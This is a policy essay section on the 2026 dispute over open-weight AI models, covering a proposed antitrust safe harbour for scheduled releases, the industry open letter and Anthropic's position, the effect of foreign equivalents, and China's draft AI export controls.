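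### A safe harbour in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes to encourage open release instead of only limiting it. Leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, laboratories would receive this protection if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

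This safe harbour covers only antitrust claims, so it wouldn't protect a laboratory from lawsuits by people harmed by its model. The exchange is still attractive because American companies currently publish weights when it suits them, which makes it hard to plan a product around the next release. The Institute thinks this is a major reason developers who want to run and modify a model themselves increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. A regular supply of tested American models would give these developers an alternative, and competition between the companies hosting those models would push prices towards the cost of computing.

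A publication schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, though. If a laboratory must publish a model by June to keep its legal protection, a failed test in May could cause it to lose that protection. The agreement should let the laboratory substitute an older or weaker model without penalty. It would also have to address distillation, which is easier with open weights. Publishing somewhat older models would limit how much rivals could gain from distillation.

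### The dispute over restricting open weights

The argument intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Microsoft and Meta were among the signatories, but Anthropic did not sign. Masnick (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, after people noticed their absence.

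The letter's supporters argue that open weights let more people take part in the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers control over the tools they depend on. They also expect wide access to help people build safeguards and to benefit defenders more than attackers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarizes part of their case as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The argument is that criminals will get open weights anyway, so a restriction mainly takes them away from the people criminals attack. The letter also defends distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers shouldn't confuse with theft, a passage that surprised Willison.

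On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports the group's argument that lower AI costs and other benefits reach companies across many industries. This is probably the hardest argument for a regulator to dismiss, because a factory or an insurer that runs an open-weight model isn't competing to build the most capable one, but would pay more if the law left it with a few closed suppliers.

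In a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic denies ever having asked for a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also worries that criminals will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may increase that risk, but banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

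Amodei therefore proposes keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but doubts that defenders will always benefit more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

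David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that extra scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with large companies using safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Masnick notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and argues that its proposals would take away most of what makes such models useful. Anthropic stands to gain if its open competitors face higher costs. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the tests and thresholds, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

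Both sides reject a general ban and would deal with improper distillation through targeted rules. They disagree mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable model that anyone can download. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle this. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how well society can defend itself, so a regulator would also need evidence about society's defenses. The answer probably differs between hacking and biology, which is another reason to judge each danger separately.

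### When equivalent weights are published abroad

An American or European rule can stop only local developers from publishing a model, and the internet makes foreign models just as easy to download. Mishcon de Reya doubts that restrictions would keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. Licence terms haven't prevented forbidden uses either. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

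A national rule can still give defenders time. Suppose an American company withholds the weights of a dangerous model in January and a foreign company publishes an equivalent in May. The rule has kept the capability from ordinary criminals for four months, which defenders can use to fix the flaws the model finds. After May, withholding the American model adds much less safety but burdens researchers and businesses as much as before, and they are likely to switch to the foreign model. A regulator should therefore review the decision when a foreign equivalent appears. It shouldn't lift the restriction automatically or let the developer decide whether the two models are equivalent.

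The benefit is greatest when the country's own laboratories are ahead, because people then can't download an equivalent model from elsewhere. Most of the best open weights now come from abroad, which reduces the benefit.

Governments also have some power over how people use foreign weights. They can set conditions for local companies that host a model, decline to buy products built on it, and ask platforms to display warnings. These measures protect ordinary customers from a badly tested model, but they don't affect someone running a copy at home. Chip controls make it harder to train the next model, but do nothing about the weights people already have. Amodei calls these controls the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States, and expects them to reduce dangerous releases indirectly.

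China's government could affect the supply of open weights much more directly than any American rule could. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft is nearly the reverse of the American order that forced Anthropic to switch off hosted models.

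The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so the models that people abroad can download today would stay available. It also offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A new model's weights aren't public until the developer publishes them, so the first release might need one of these simpler licences. If so, Chinese officials could delay or refuse a release that worried them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

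That licence could become a useful safety check if officials asked for worst-case test results before granting it. It could also serve purely commercial or political ends, and the exemption doesn't require a safety test. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global and include China to work. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing them. Even without identical laws, the two governments could begin by accepting each other's test results for one danger, using the same reference models, and agreeing to warn each other before a company publishes weights that fail.
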